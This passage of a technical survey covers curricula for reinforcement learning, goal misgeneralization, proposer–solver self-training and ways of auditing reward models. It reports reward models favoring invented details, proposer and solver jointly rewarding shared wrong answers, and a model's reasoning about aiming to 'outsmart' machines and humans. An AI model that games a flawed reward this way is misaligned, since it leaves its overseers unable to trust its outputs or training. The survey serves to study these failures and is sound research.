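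Two other common estimates of regret need no second agent. One takes the highest return ever achieved on a level and subtracts the return that the policy currently predicts. The other averages how far results exceed the policy's predictions. Rutherford and colleagues tested both on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. The first estimate rose slightly with the policy's success rate, although regret on a solvable level should fall as success rises. The second varied so much that levels the policy had mastered often scored as highly as useful ones. Agents therefore spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. The researchers suspect that the policy's predictions are inaccurate because the robot senses only part of its surroundings, and both estimates depend on those predictions.

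The theory itself held up better. When the researchers restricted the levels to solvable ones, they could calculate regret almost exactly, and a curriculum based on it matched the best method in the study. The same score did poorly on unrestricted levels because it gave every unsolvable level the maximum regret.

The researchers propose their own method, which chooses levels by *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero for levels that the policy always or never solves. The method tries the policy on thousands of random levels, keeps the most learnable, and draws part of the training from those. It beat the existing regret-based methods in all four environments studied. In the single-robot task, the methods had similar average success rates, and the advantage appeared on the levels where each policy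 did worst. The definition of learnability applies only to tasks with a simple success or failure.

Learnability also misses some mazes where regret is high. A policy that always runs to the corner has a success rate of 0 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes get the same learnability as unsolvable ones, even though their regret is as high as possible. A real policy may sometimes reach the cheese by chance, which would raise the score slightly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether curricula based on learnability prevent goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

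### A theorem about the wrong goal

The mouse that runs to the corner is an example of goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove when this can occur under two training objectives. They start with a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can fall short of the best true return by more than some amount $C$. On the remaining levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a small share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of the situations the policy meets in use.

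The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed distribution. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy meets this standard but pursues the proxy perfectly in use, where it falls short of the best true return by more than $\beta C$. The policy meets the standard because pursuing the proxy loses no return on most training levels and at most 1 on the rest, which lowers the average by no more than $\alpha$. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

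The second theorem concerns minimax regret. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training brings the worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of 0, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution of levels, including the one it meets in use. This holds no matter how rare distinguishing levels are in the original training distribution. The corner-running mouse has a worst-case regret of 1, so it fails this test by a wide margin even though it passes the first.

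The designers do not have to know what the proxy is or which levels are distinguishing, but they need an adversary that can find the levels with the highest regret, or come close. The levels available for training must include those that matter in use. The reward must also be reliable on rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong on those levels.

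That last assumption is especially doubtful when the reward is learned. Suppose a reward model gives the mouse 1 point for reaching cheese and, by mistake, 5 points for touching a yellow sponge. Sponges are rare, so randomly chosen tasks would seldom expose the error. But a mouse that correctly ignores the sponge has high regret under the reward model, so the adversary will fill the training with sponges until the mouse pursues them. A regret-based curriculum can therefore correct a policy that has learned the wrong goal from an accurate reward, but it can also amplify errors in the reward.

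### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a correct reward in three mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was reaching the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key was useful. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a policy that pursued keys as an end in themselves wasted time collecting too many. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%.

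With domain randomization, the policy pursued the proxy in the corner and key mazes until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the earlier CoinRun experiment, 2% could prevent it, so the amount needed varies by task.

The researchers compared this with two regret-based curricula. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly changes stored levels to produce similar ones. In most cases, both trained on distinguishing levels far more often than they would appear by chance. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested produced policies that sought the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did so in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, but only when a graph algorithm calculated the best achievable return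 exactly.

That calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. When the researchers replaced it with the highest return achieved so far, ACCEL did worse in the key maze than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in that maze's distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely earned a high return by chance. The estimate of the best achievable return therefore stayed too low, which made regret look small on those levels, and the curriculum gave them too little emphasis. Curricula also can't select levels that the generator never produces, so when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the policies pursued the proxy. A variant of ACCEL whose random changes could create distinguishing levels was able to prevent this.

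The proof therefore covers an ideal procedure that engineers cannot yet run on complex tasks. The experiments still support using a regret-based curriculum when the best achievable return can be computed or easily estimated. To check such a curriculum, an engineer would have to examine the regret estimates as well as the reward, because a correct reward did not help the agents in the key maze.

### Absolute Zero's proposer and solver

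Unlike a maze generator, which can produce only mazes, a language model can write tasks of almost any kind, but some will be ambiguous or impossible, and others will come with a wrong answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by restricting the tasks to short Python programs. The same language model writes the tasks, as the *proposer*, and answers them, as the *solver*. Training started from a single program that returns its input, and used no questions or answers written by people.

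Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The solver gets two of these and has to work out the third. When it has to write the program, it gets several examples of inputs and outputs and a short description. The system uses a task for training only if the program finishes without errors, avoids certain risky packages, and produces the same output when run twice. The program's actual output then serves as the correct answer.

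The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, apart from penalties for bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar r$ over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a solvable task with a reward of 0 or 1, regret is $1 - \bar r$. The proposer's reward therefore equals regret, except that it is 0 for tasks the solver never solves. With eight attempts per task, the measures compare as follows.

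| Successful attempts | Regret, if the task is solvable | Learnability | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.11 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost always gets wrong. It also shares a flaw with learnability, because it gives no reward to a valid task on which the solver always makes the same mistake.

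The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on examples that people had selected. Training the proposer contributed little to the gain. In a test with a related model, the average was 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver.

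Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, describe Absolute Zero as ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers over whatever distribution of tasks the proposer produces. The weighted sum from the mazes therefore applies here, with the proposer setting the weights. They sampled 800 questions from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder. They also tried a reward that was highest when the solver succeeded half the time, which lowered final accuracy by 2%. When they allowed many attempts per problem, the original model did at least as well as the trained one. This suggests that training mainly made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

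Absolute Zero also reports "uh-oh moments", alarming passages of reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote after this training. In one, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Such passages are weak evidence of a goal, since language models can produce dramatic text for many reasons. But neither the proposer's reward nor the solver's depends on what the reasoning contains, so the training would not discourage such text if the answers were right. Zhao and colleagues say that they did not address how to manage self-improving systems safely, and that their method still needs oversight.

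### What happens without the gate

In Absolute Zero, the checks on proposed programs act as a *gate* that keeps invalid tasks out of training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a gate matters compared with the rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to propose Python programs and predict their output. The gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. When the gate was off, any response in a readable format could be used for training.

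They also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers, as in the majority-vote methods described earlier. The proposer earned more when the solver got its task wrong more often, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers ran seven combinations and repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Final accuracy was as follows.

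| Answer used for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Proposer's claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
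| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate improved greatly and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, their agreement was almost perfect and their accuracy almost zero. Solvers rewarded for predicting the real output failed because the training pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because Python can change the order of some collections. A correct prediction for one run could then be wrong for the next.

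The second problem can't occur in the small language, where outputs never vary. In that language, solvers trained on real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, while those trained on agreement still got worse. Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate is redundant in this language if the solver's reward uses real outputs. The figures only partly support this, because solvers rewarded this way finished at 61% with the gate and at 50% or 58% without it. Each score comes from 150 test questions, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

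Pu and colleagues compared the two Python runs that had no gate and rewarded the solver for agreement. The solver collapsed into perfect but empty agreement in fewer steps when real outputs determined the proposer's reward. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. Because the solver's reward did not favor the right answer, the better tasks only brought it to a wrong one sooner. With the gate on, the solver trained with the same pair of rewards reached 67%. The pattern may be specific to Python. In the small language, the solver paired with the better-informed proposer finished at 38%, compared with 18% for the other.

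Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tested, but earlier results give reason for caution about extending this to other tasks. A model that learned from majority votes on the DAPO mathematics problems collapsed, even though those problems all had known answers and a gate would presumably have admitted them. Even when a gate removes tasks without a definite answer, a solver's agreement with itself does not show that its answer is correct.

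### Small leaks in the gate

Real gates make mistakes, so the researchers also ran the two rewards that ignore real outputs with a gate that let through a fixed share of the invalid Python programs. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on test programs barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% at a share of 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%. A combined score that included other, easier kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so an engineer who relied on it would have missed the collapse. The gap during training was a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the real outputs that the rewards left out.

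In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of invalid programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% under a strict gate. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, where the same leak had only a small effect when it was present from the start. Variation between runs may explain some of the difference.

Even under a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool late in training, and learning stalled once the model had reused the older tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute the stall to the proposer's limited ability to write new problems of suitable difficulty, not to the gate. Loosening the gate to let in up to 20% of invalid programs did not noticeably increase the share of outputs that entered the pool, and the strict gate gave the best test accuracy. The researchers suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

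Running a program twice also can't guarantee that its output never changes. A program that prints one result in 90% of runs and another in 10% has a $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, chance of printing the same result both times and passing. More runs would catch more of these programs but use more compute.

### When proposer and solver share a mistake

Most factual questions have answers that can't be checked by running a program. In Dr. Zero, a system for training models to search for information, a proposer reads a source document and writes a question and its answer. A solver tries the question five times. The proposer's reward is highest if exactly one attempt matches its answer, falls with each further match, and is zero if none or all of them match.

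*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) examines what happens when the proposer's answer is wrong. At first the solver is unlikely to make the same mistake, so no attempt matches and the proposer earns nothing. But the solver also trains on the proposer's answers. Suppose it learns a wrong date from one question about a document and repeats it once in five attempts at a later question about the same document. The proposer then earns full reward for a question with a wrong answer, so training pushes it to write more such questions. The researchers call this *co-cheating*, but they stress that the term does not imply an intention to cooperate.

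The system ran for three rounds with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. Co-cheating was measured as the share of checked attempts in which the solver and the proposer gave the same wrong answer. Between the first and third rounds, it rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for the smaller model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the larger. The system's own training signal improved over the same period because these matches counted as successes.

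One possible remedy is to check each answer before training on it. The researchers had the same model answer each proposed question three times with the source document and three times without it, and kept the question only if the majority answers matched. Six answers from one model can all contain the same error, and shared wrong answers fell only slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%.

Their main method, CrossFit, changes which solver determines the proposer's reward. It divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. The solver trained on one group scores the questions written from the other, so it can't have learned a document's wrong answers from earlier questions about that document. The main solver still trains on everything. With CrossFit, shared wrong answers fell to 3.0% and 3.7%.

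Further tests on a fixed set of 3,000 questions indicate that the improvement came from separating the documents. When a solver trained on the other documents did the scoring, shared wrong answers occurred in 0.4% and 0.1% of cases. With a second solver trained on the same documents as the questions, the rates were 6.4% and 8.7%, no clear improvement over the original arrangement. Splitting the questions at random, so that questions about one document could fall in both groups, gave rates of 5.0% and 6.2%. A second model is therefore of little use as a check if it has learned from the same wrong answers.

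The auditor, an AI model called GPT-6 Astra, decided which answers were wrong by comparing each one with evidence from the source document, and it left unclear cases unresolved. Its judgements were not used in training, so the models could not learn which answers it would accept. But if it makes the same errors as the models it checked, the true rate of shared wrong answers is higher than reported.

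Separate tests on 1,325 questions from established benchmarks make the overall finding more credible, because they did not rely on the auditor. Three rounds of the original method raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 38.4% to 40.0% and the larger model's from 40.9% to 42.8%. With CrossFit, accuracy reached 48.8% for the smaller model and 51.2% for the larger. CrossFit still left many errors in the training data. In the last round, about 18% of the proposer's answers were wrong for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Chen and colleagues also point out that the two extra solvers may share mistakes from their original training or from overlapping documents.

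### Formal verification as a gate

Some programs can be checked by *formal verification*, which is stronger than running them. Someone writes a specification that states in logic what the program must do for every permitted input, and a verifier checks a proof that the program does it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-training system that uses this method. A proposer writes specifications, and a solver writes Rust programs together with the proofs. The solver may learn only from solutions that a verifier called Verus accepts.

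Verus is *sound*, meaning any program it accepts meets its specification. It is not *complete*, because it sometimes rejects a correct program it cannot verify. The researchers therefore trained the solver only to imitate accepted solutions and did not penalize rejected ones, which might have been correct.

The method started from 274 specifications derived from human-written problems and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on a separate set of programming problems to 25%. Repeated training on the original specifications alone reached 11%. When the solver trained on all its solutions, without verification, the rate was also 11%. Removing verification roughly halved the success rate on the other two problem sets as well. Removing the difficulty labels that guided the proposer had a much smaller effect, an average drop of 5.6%.

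The damage from removing verification was milder than the collapse in the Python experiments. One reason may be that Wilf and colleagues retrained the solver from the original model in every round, so errors could persist in the training data but did not build up in the parameters. The two studies also used different tasks and training methods, so comparing them cannot show whether the retraining explains the difference.

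Verus checks that a program does what its specification requires, but the specification may not require what anyone wanted. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only a sorted list. In this system, a language model writes the new specifications, and they are checked only for being well formed, so an empty or misleading specification can enter training with a valid proof. The seed problems limit this risk because the model sees earlier specifications as examples, but those examples increasingly include ones it wrote itself.

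### Tasks no verifier can check

Many tasks can't be formally specified because nobody can state precisely what counts as success. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to use software tools, such as those for booking or searching, without human data. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the tool call it considers correct. A program can check that the chosen tool is on the list, that the call includes all the required information, and that its values appear in the request.

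These checks are useful but shallow. If the request is for a table for 4 people at 7 o'clock and the proposer's answer books a table for 7 people at 4 o'clock, the answer passes because the tool exists, nothing is missing, and both numbers appear in the request. To catch such a mistake, the system relies on the solver, which rates how well the call fits the request and whose own answers must agree with the proposer's. Both roles start from the same language model, so they may misread a request in the same way. The method still improved the original model's performance on tool-use tests by 92.5%, so such mistakes did not prevent learning.

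*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals AI systems use to improve themselves, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. It finds that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they can't. The ranking does not cover the choice of what to check, which the survey treats as a separate problem.

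A curriculum decides how much weight each kind of task gets when it chooses which tasks to admit. If it admits only tasks with a reliable check, it gives no weight to a question about a lease, however much its designers care about such questions. Some of what the policy learns may still carry over to tasks the curriculum excludes. Absolute Zero's training on Python programs raised the code model's average score in mathematics by 15.2 points, although none of its training tasks came from the mathematics tests. But mathematics problems also have definite answers, so tests could measure the gain. Engineers would need some other way to judge whether the policy had become better or worse at answering questions about leases.

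## Testing and interpreting a learned objective directly

Engineers who want to know whether training will improve a chatbot's answers about leases can start by testing the reward, often before they train anything on it. The methods differ in how much access they need.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Scores for a fixed set of answers with known labels | Accuracy |
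| Bias search | Scores for any answer the tester chooses | Features that the reward wrongly favors |
| Decomposition | Scores, and copies of a policy saved during training | A weighted list of objectives in plain language |
| Reward distance | Scores from two rewards, one of them trusted | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Internal inspection | The reward model's parameters | Components or features that affect the score |

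### Benchmarks of labeled answers

A benchmark for reward models is a set of prompts with answers already marked as right or wrong. The reward model scores every answer, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer scores highest. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, paired one right answer with one wrong one, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses three wrong answers for each right one, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25%.

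The 1,865 prompts test factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and "ties". About 70% are previously unpublished questions that users had asked chatbots, so existing reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin wider than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise, training might push a policy to say "red" every time.

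Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best, an open 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork-V2-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 84.6% on factual accuracy and 66.3% on following exact instructions. The labels are more reliable in some categories than in others. A program can check whether an answer avoids the letter "u", but for factual accuracy the researchers relied mainly on two language models agreeing, so a label would be wrong if both made the same mistake.

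A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it chooses among finished answers better than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then let each of 113 reward models pick its favorite. The average quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward model suited the policy, the trained policies averaged about 60, whether the benchmark score was as low as 49.8 or as high as 68.5. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, the trained policies did much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

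This difference makes sense because picking the best of 16 finished answers is much like taking the benchmark, whereas reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy gives. Razin and colleagues also proved that a policy can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks answers correctly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues advise engineers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

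A good average score can also hide a specific fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and still found long-known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with less familiar biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of answers. But researchers have to suspect a fault before they can test for it this way. OpenAI's goblin audit likewise began with words that people had already noticed.

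### Scoring every possible one-word answer

If an answer can be only one token long, a tester can score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

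Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. One had "LOVE" at the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other had "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, but developers document that data too poorly for anyone to confirm this.

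Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although frequency has nothing to do with greatness. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models for a prompt about the worst thing ever, but in only two for a prompt about the best. They think the reward models may have inherited the effect from the language models they were built on.

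The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with people's, using a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average between a reward model and the website was 0.29, so they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. The average between two reward models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 200th among the website's visitors and about 6,600th among the reward models. Some disagreement is expected because the visitors are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not, but a gap as large as the one for "Black people" still needs an explanation.

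This search is exhaustive within its range, but the range is tiny. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. A chatbot in training also rarely gives one-word answers, and the researchers acknowledge it is unclear how much these preferences affect a trained policy.

### Automated searches for unknown biases

A language model can suggest possible biases in a reward model that people would not think of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used this idea to search for biases in the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. Their search starts with a topic, such as requests for a chatbot's opinion of politicians. Several language models answer questions on the topic, the reward model scores the answers, and another language model suggests features that high-scoring answers seem to share.

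A shared feature might only accompany something else that the reward model scores highly, so the researchers test its effect directly. A language model rewrites each answer twice, once with the feature and once without, changing as little else as possible. The researchers then measure how much the feature raises the reward on average and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version that has it. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward but the judge prefers the version without it in most cases. The search keeps the most promising features, uses a language model to generate variations, and repeats.

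One line of variations shows why the repetition is useful, because it led to a flaw in a leading reward model that nobody had listed as likely. The search began with spelling mistakes because one sampled answer contained a typo. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 on average and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The final version, three spaces between words, raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred it only 3% of the time.

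A more worrying bias appeared in questions about events that never happened, where the search found that the reward model favored answers with a short quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader problem and tested the effect of invented details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of the time. The same reward model had led RewardBench 2 and scored 84.6% on that benchmark's factual questions.

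The full search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates in seven of them. In a final test, the researchers used new prompts and rewriters from three companies, since a single rewriter might introduce some other change along with the feature. Ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven had passed earlier checks, so a list from such a search needs a fresh test before anyone acts on it.

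These results show that many of the reported biases are real, but not how many the search overlooked. To study that, the researchers planted biases in an ordinary reward model by adding a bonus for one of three features: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings, or using lists. They also added random noise to imitate everything else that affects a score. The first step of the search could suggest the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. With only ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain. The planted features were also easy to describe, and the test covered only the first step, so it provides little evidence about subtle biases or the complete search.

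The search is especially likely to miss two kinds of bias. It may never propose a feature absent from the sampled answers, although variations sometimes reach one, as they did with the triple spaces. It will also discard any bias that the judge shares. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reward model both rated the same misleading style highly, the search would treat that style as a good quality.

*BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar loop for finding biases in language models used as judges. New biases became rarer with each round, which could mean that few were left or that the model proposing them could not generate more. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspicious habits in one reward model by examining 50 pairs of answers it had scored. These habits included favoring redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Reward models retrained on examples targeting the habits became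 more resistant to superficial features in two separate tests, which is good evidence that at least some of the habits were correctly identified.

### Breaking a reward into plain-language objectives

A list of biases leaves out what a reward gets right. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to describe the whole reward with a method called Obj-Disco. In its simplest form, the description is a weighted sum

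$$r(x, y) \approx \sum_k w_k\, g_k(x, y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $g_k$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the answer meets objective $k$. The objectives are short phrases, such as "increase response length and verbosity".

The method requires a policy already trained on the reward, with copies saved during training. It looks for prompts where the current sum predicts the reward badly and shows a language model how the policy's answers to them changed during training. The language model proposes objectives that might explain the change, and the method picks the one that reduces the error most. It keeps that objective only if several judges can score it consistently from the description and its average score follows a smooth trend over training. Then it looks for what the sum still fails to explain.

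The researchers tested Obj-Disco on an open reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One run gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. They repeated the analysis 34 times, and 58.8% of the runs listed a misaligned objective, as judged by a language model. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem about four times in ten. If runs are independent, three would all miss it about 7% of the time. Asking a language model to name the objectives directly from a random sample of answers never produced a misaligned one. Choosing from a list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance produced one in 44.1% of runs, a rate close enough to Obj-Disco's that the difference could be due to chance.

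To check the descriptions, the researchers replaced the reward with the weighted sum, trained a new policy on it, and scored that policy with the original reward. The formula in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* passed a similar test when it replaced a learned network. In every setting, the researchers' new policy earned more than 90% of the original policy's reward. That percentage is easy to interpret when every objective has a natural zero, as in the experiments where the researchers built the reward themselves, but a reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. If one policy averages 2 points and another 4, the ratio is 50%, but adding 10 points to every score makes it 86% without changing either policy.

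Human judgements gave more modest support. People saw an answer from the original policy and chose the most similar of four answers, each from a different policy. They chose the answer from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative and 25% for guessing. The description captures part of what the policy learned from the reward, but people usually judged one of the other three answers closer. It also covers only what changed in one policy, so Obj-Disco has no data from which to discover that the reward gives a high score to something that policy never produced.

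### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When engineers have a trusted reward, they can compare the learned reward with it. Usually they instead train a policy on the learned reward and check whether it behaves well, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a simple case where this fails. Suppose a user prefers situation A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the learned reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

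Subtracting one reward's scores from the other's doesn't work either. Doubling all of a reward function's values can make the difference large without changing the best policy, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but lead to opposite behavior. Shaping, which moves reward earlier or later without changing the best policy, was one reason comparisons could not identify a unique reward. It can also make two equivalent rewards look unrelated. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that removes differences in scale and shaping before comparing rewards.

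The first step removes shaping. Let $M(s)$ be the average reward for a move that starts in situation $s$, with a random action and a random destination, and let $\bar{M}$ be the average of $M$ over random situations. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $R$, EPIC replaces $R$ with

$$R + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma \bar{M}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Anything that shaping adds then cancels. The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, which removes differences in scale, and converts it to a distance:

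$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a delivery robot can end each step in the hall or at the door, wherever it started. Reward A gives 1 point whenever a step ends at the door. Reward B adds the shaping term $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to A at each step, where $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\Phi$ is 4 at the door and 0 in the hall. Reward C has the opposite goal, giving 1 point whenever a step ends in the hall, plus the same shaping term.

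| Step | A | B | C | A and B, adjusted | C, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hall to door | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Door to hall | 0 | −4 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Door to door | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Before the adjustment, A has a correlation of 0.6 with B and 0.24 with C, so C looks slightly similar to A. After the adjustment, A and B are identical and C is their exact opposite. The EPIC distance from A is 0 for B and 1 for C, and multiplying B by ten would not change either distance.

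A small distance also limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for two rewards, and $G_A$ the return measured by the first. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

where $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the first reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which either policy makes some move more often than the sample contains it. If a policy keeps making a move that appears once in a million samples, $K$ can be near a million and the guarantee becomes useless.

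*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the theory with a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. These also ignore a further harmless difference, which is how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes when the average stays the same. The paper proves that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. A small distance means that optimizing the wrong reward can't do much harm, and a large one means that it could do real harm for some pair of policies. EPIC guarantees neither under the paper's definition of regret, which covers any two policies and not just the best ones. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) interprets the scale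 for one such distance. On that scale, 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5, where almost all pairs of rewards fall, means no relation.

The stronger guarantee depends on knowing how the environment works, which EPIC does not require. Gleave and colleagues point out that if an environment moves the agent at random regardless of its actions, even opposite rewards cause no regret, so a distance calculated without considering the environment cannot guarantee that harm will occur. Because EPIC does not depend on the environment, engineers can use it to anticipate a changed environment, but it also requires scores for moves that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward was not trained on such moves and may score them inaccurately.

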